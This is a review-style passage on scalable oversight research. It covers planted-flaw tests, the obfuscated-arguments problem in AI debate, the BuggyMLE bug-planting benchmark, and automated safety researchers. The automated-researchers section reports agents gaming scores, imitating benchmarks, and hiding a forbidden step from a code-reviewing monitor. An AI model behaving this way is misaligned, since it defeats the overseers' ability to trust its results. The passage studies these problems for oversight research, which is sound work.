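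But people also need oversight where a check exists but misses some errors. Yu and colleagues found that about one in five fixes that passed the tests of SWE-Bench Verified failed more demanding ones. A developer using the original tests would want an overseer who could catch those fixes, and an experiment with a better hidden test suite measures that ability.

#### Do all constructed-answer tasks have a cheap check?

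Anyone with a logic puzzle's list of conditions can quickly test a proposed answer. With a planted flaw, there may be only a record of the change to check an answer against. If a researcher changes a dose in a medical manuscript from 5 mg to 50 mg, they know about the error only because they made it. There may be no program that could find it, and another expert might overlook it.

Planting flaws can therefore supply answer keys for work that no program can grade, as the medical journals showed. But it works only when the change certainly makes the work worse, as a wrong dose does. Safety research also involves judgments, such as how far a result for one AI model applies to a more capable one. If experts disagree about the original judgment, a researcher who alters it can't be sure of having planted a flaw.

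#### Does hiding the check solve the problem?

The overseer never sees the check, so a program with hidden tests looks just like a program without any. This partly answers the objection, since it suggests that a method that helps with one should help with the other. However, checkable tasks may still differ from uncheckable ones in other ways.

Criticism of checkable work is usually easy to confirm, which may be why some AI judges gained more from debates about code than from debates about little-known history. But if a critic claims that a set of safety tests is too narrow, the judge needs about the same expertise to assess that claim as to assess the tests.

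AI models may also be better at checkable tasks, because developers can train them on whether their answers are correct. A strong model might then find many more errors in code than its judge does, but hardly any more weaknesses in a research plan. An experiment on code would show how useful a well-informed critic is, but developers would then use the method on tasks where they have no such critic.

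Finally, experts in a checkable field find out when they are wrong. A programmer who misunderstands how a language rounds numbers will eventually see a test fail. People who forecast the risks of future AI systems are corrected much less often, so they could share a mistaken assumption for years, and a second or third opinion from the same group would not expose it.

Together these differences make it doubtful that a success rate measured on code applies to safety research, but they don't show that the methods fail there. To settle the question, researchers would need evidence from work that can't be checked easily, which is the hardest kind to get.

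### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if an honest debater can point out what is wrong with a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a case where the honest debater can't do this, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one step is wrong, but can't tell which.

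For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps that all look plausible, one of which is false. If the judge has time to check 20 steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2%. The judge can't reject the argument for its length, because a sound argument may need 1,000 steps too. An honest debater who says "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which" sounds just like a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument.

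Recchia and colleagues list obfuscated arguments among several pressures on debaters that seem likely to get worse as questions become harder. They also point out that accuracy could fall on harder questions for two reasons. Judges might make more mistakes without favoring either side, or debaters on both sides might increasingly resort to misleading arguments. Only the second would teach a model to be dishonest, and researchers need to know where the errors are to tell the two apart.

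A planted flaw always has a recorded location, and a capable critic can usually find it with enough effort. Ordinary planted-flaw tests therefore don't cover obfuscated arguments, which are built so that nobody can find the flaw. A critic could find 95% of planted bugs and still be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

#### Building one on purpose

Researchers could, however, construct an obfuscated argument by working backwards. They would choose two prime numbers and multiply them. A quick standard test shows that the product is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough.

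A dishonest debater could then argue that the product is prime by splitting the possible values of its smaller factor into a million ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The researchers know which one because they chose the primes, but neither debater can work it out.

This would give researchers an answer key for an argument whose flaw none of the participants can locate. The experiment would still be artificial, because researchers would have to forbid the honest debater from winning by teaching the judge the quick test. It also couldn't show how often a model would produce such arguments about real questions.

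#### Replies from debate theory

Later work on debate tries to remove the problem by changing the rules. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have the debaters argue about a computation they can spell out step by step. An honest debater who can carry out the computation can compare its own steps with the opponent's and point to one that is wrong. Their guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially more computing power. But it covers only questions that the honest debater can answer with such a procedure, so it doesn't cover a researcher's hunch that an idea is promising.

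*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate that no longer requires anyone to find the false step. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover may then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

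In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all the steps are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. The prover can challenge any single estimate, but raising one of them to 100% barely changes the combined probability.

The same example shows the method's main limitation. If the estimator had given 99.99% instead, the total would be about 90%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, far too small for a judge to notice, would reverse the verdict. The guarantee therefore holds only if the prover has an argument that such small errors can't overturn, much like the "sufficiently stable" problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. We don't know whether important questions in safety research have such arguments,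 and we can't find out from experiments with short programs.

### BuggyMLE and adjustable difficulty

Debate theory can describe problems of any size, but only under assumptions that are hard to verify. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment instead, planting increasing numbers of bugs in machine-learning programs and measuring whether the tasks became harder in the same way as human-written tasks.

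#### Predicting difficulty from the code

They first looked for a formula that predicts how many tasks AI models solve in a coding benchmark. They took ten measurements, such as the number of files in a program and the number of lines that the correct solution changes. They put these on a common scale and combined them into three scores: *R* for the size of the program, *D* for how much its files depend on each other, and *P* for the size of the solution. After fitting the scores to models' results on eight public benchmarks, they defined the Code Complexity Index in proportion to:

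−0.64*R* + 0.34*D* + 0.99*P*

Difficulty is rescaled so that the easiest of the eight benchmarks scores 0 and the hardest scores 1. Models solve an average of 71% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, the easiest, and none in ProgramBench, the hardest, which requires rebuilding whole programs from scratch.

The index accounts for 95.1% of the variation in average solve rates across the benchmarks (R² = 0.951), but Wu and colleagues fitted four numbers to only eight benchmarks, which makes a close fit easier to get. They also predicted each benchmark's average solve rate from the other seven and were off by only 4.8 percentage points on average, which is better evidence for the index.

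The minus sign in front of *R* means that a larger program counts as easier if the other scores stay the same. Wu and colleagues treat this as an adjustment for benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified, which has large programs but small solutions. The sign may reflect the particular eight benchmarks they had more than anything general about code. Solution size matters most, explaining about three-quarters of the variation by itself.

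#### Planting the bugs

An AI agent explores a working program and adds bugs wherever they seem to fit. The researchers set the difficulty by specifying how many files and lines it must change. They keep the result only if the program crashes or its performance drops clearly more than it normally varies between runs.

Some of the changes may be harmless, so a second agent, called the oracle, tests each one separately on the original program. It records the changes that reduce performance as bugs and the rest as decoys.

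A third agent then tries to repair the program without seeing the original or any description of the bugs. A full repair must restore at least 99% of the original performance, and a language model must confirm that every recorded bug was genuinely fixed. The repaired program must still run the parts that contained the bugs, so the agent can't succeed by bypassing those parts.

Wu and colleagues built four versions of each of 22 programs and tested 14 models, including four they had trained themselves. The best solve rate fell from 95% with one bug to 9% with about 50 bugs. This broadly followed the trend of the public benchmarks.

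| Bugs in each program | Best model's full repairs | Claude Opus 5.5's full repairs | Expected if Opus fixed each bug independently 95.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 95% |
| 5 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 7 of 22 (32%) | 79% |
| 10 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 63% |
| About 50 (23 to 60) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 10% |

The last column shows how much of the fall could come simply from having more bugs to fix. A model that fixes 95.5% of bugs will fix all 50 in a program only about 10% of the time, even if none is harder than the single bug in the easiest version. The actual results for five and ten bugs are much worse than this calculation would give, so something else must also have made those versions harder, perhaps bugs hiding one another's effects. But there is no sign in the results that individual bugs became harder to fix as their number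 rose from five to 50.

A task with a 9% solve rate may therefore be hard only because it is long, with each step within a current model's ability. Length is a real part of the difficulty of overseeing large projects, but such a task doesn't show how a model, let alone an overseer, would cope with a single problem beyond its understanding.

#### Realistic bugs

A machine-learning expert examined 30 of the planted bugs and judged 27 of them plausible in real software. With one expert and 30 bugs, the true share could easily be between about 73% and 98%. A language model gave nearly half of a larger set a realism score of 4 or 5 out of 5.

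All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined in detail fixed the most realistic bugs least often. These bugs were typically design choices that seem reasonable but suit the data badly, such as throwing away too many training examples. A reader can't identify such a bug from the code alone, because the same line might be right for other data.

Many of the planted bugs came with a comment justifying the change, which makes them resemble a persuasive AI system's work more than mechanically generated mutants do. But an overseer could also learn that a line with an unusually careful justification is probably the altered one, which would make the comments an artifact of how the test was built.

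Models also had particular trouble with bugs that didn't affect the score they could see. In one case, a bug shifted the program's predictions by one label. The program's score on the practice data stayed at 0.953, while its score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017.

#### Hard to repair, easy to reject

These results measure how hard it is to repair a program, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to accept one. Adding bugs makes that decision easier because, as with the *BMJ* manuscripts, more flaws mean more chances to notice one. An overseer with an independent 10% chance of noticing each bug would notice at least one in more than 99% of programs with 50 bugs, the version that almost no model could repair.

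In other tasks too, the difficulty of solving differs from the difficulty of overseeing. Making a timetable for a large school is hard, but checking that no teacher has two classes at once is easy. If an AI system instead reports that no timetable is possible, the overseer has no timetable to check and may have to repeat much of the search.

The repaired programs would make a better test for overseers than the broken ones. Claude Opus 5.5 restored an average of 92% of the original performance in programs with ten bugs, but fixed every bug in only 14% of them. Its attempts must include many programs that perform well but still have bugs, along with a record of which bugs remain. An overseer could review these programs without seeing the record.

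The decoys could help measure false alarms, since an overseer who flags one has objected to a change that did no measurable harm. But some decoys may be real mistakes that do not matter for the data in use, so a person would have to review them first.

*BuggyMLE* is good evidence that researchers can plant bugs to create tasks that AI models fail about as often as human-written tasks of similar structure. But the public benchmarks used for comparison are also scored automatically, so the resemblance is only between two kinds of checkable work. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their index ignores how difficult the ideas in a program are.

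### New theorems with machine-checked proofs

Mathematics now offers problems that nobody had to make hard artificially. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with help from the AI systems Claude and Codex, spent a year studying whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds in finite time. anaguma reports in *anaguma's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, that the two mathematicians released Lean-verified proofs for related problems.

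A new theorem with a machine-checked proof is a problem that nobody had managed to solve before, and it can be graded without relying on specialists' judgment, provided that the formal statement matches the original question. That combination is otherwise hard to find. The proof may also rely on ideas that most overseers have never met, which makes it one of the few ways to study oversight by people who lack the relevant concepts and still have a reliable answer key.

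An experiment could give overseers an ordinary written version of the argument, without the Lean proof, and ask whether the theorem is true. Other overseers would read the most convincing argument a model could write for the opposite conclusion. The researchers could compare how well overseers do alone, with a critic and with a debate. If most experts had expected the opposite conclusion before the proof appeared, the experiment would also test whether a method can overcome a mistake common in the field.

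The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but a model could still write a faulty argument for it, and an overseer would be right to reject that argument. To label the written argument, researchers would have to match its steps to formal statements. If they could prove one of the steps false, they would have a natural flaw with a known location.

They would also need overseers who don't already know the answer. Once a result is public, a person can look it up, and newer models may learn it in training. Developers could run the experiment before announcing the result, or use models whose training ended before the announcement.

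Famous theorems are also rare, and a thousand verdicts about one theorem still cover only one problem, just as Kwon's 24 runs covered only eight files. Less famous theorems could supply more problems, but all of them would be precise statements with definite proofs, and much of safety research doesn't involve either.

### Safety research with and without a score

Programs can measure the results of some safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls problems with a numerical result that anyone can easily verify "number-go-up tasks". One example is making a model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It is harder to find a number that shows whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

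#### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten measurable problems, including deception, sycophancy and made-up facts. They chose these problems partly because public benchmarks exist for them but not for scalable oversight.

For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results. A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

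The top-ranked method for each failure also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outperformed them on all seven.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The comparison is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that their ideas are better.

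The agents needed an overseer even though their work was scored. Improving a model on a single benchmark didn't produce a method that worked more generally. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. The researchers excluded these cases but could exclude only the cheating that the monitors detected.

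#### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better, a task with no such score. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the answer key consists of researchers' opinions.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

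Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. The figure rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

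The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others scored close to chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Performance on general tests of AI agents was a poor guide to performance on this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on those tests but scored near chance here.

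Part of the problem is that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

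The 77% measures how often experts agree, not how often they are right, so a model with better judgment than any of them would lose points wherever it disagreed. The filtering also removed the comparisons that divided the experts. There was no other way to get a usable answer key, but a research leader would most want help with those cases. Baig and colleagues planted nothing, yet they still had to make the task less like the real one to score it.

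Another way to get an answer key is to carry out the research and measure the result. The overseer gives a verdict before anyone knows the result, when there is no easy way to check the answer. But this works only for experiments that are quick and safe enough to run. Testing whether a superhuman system will remain honest after its release is neither quick nor safe enough.
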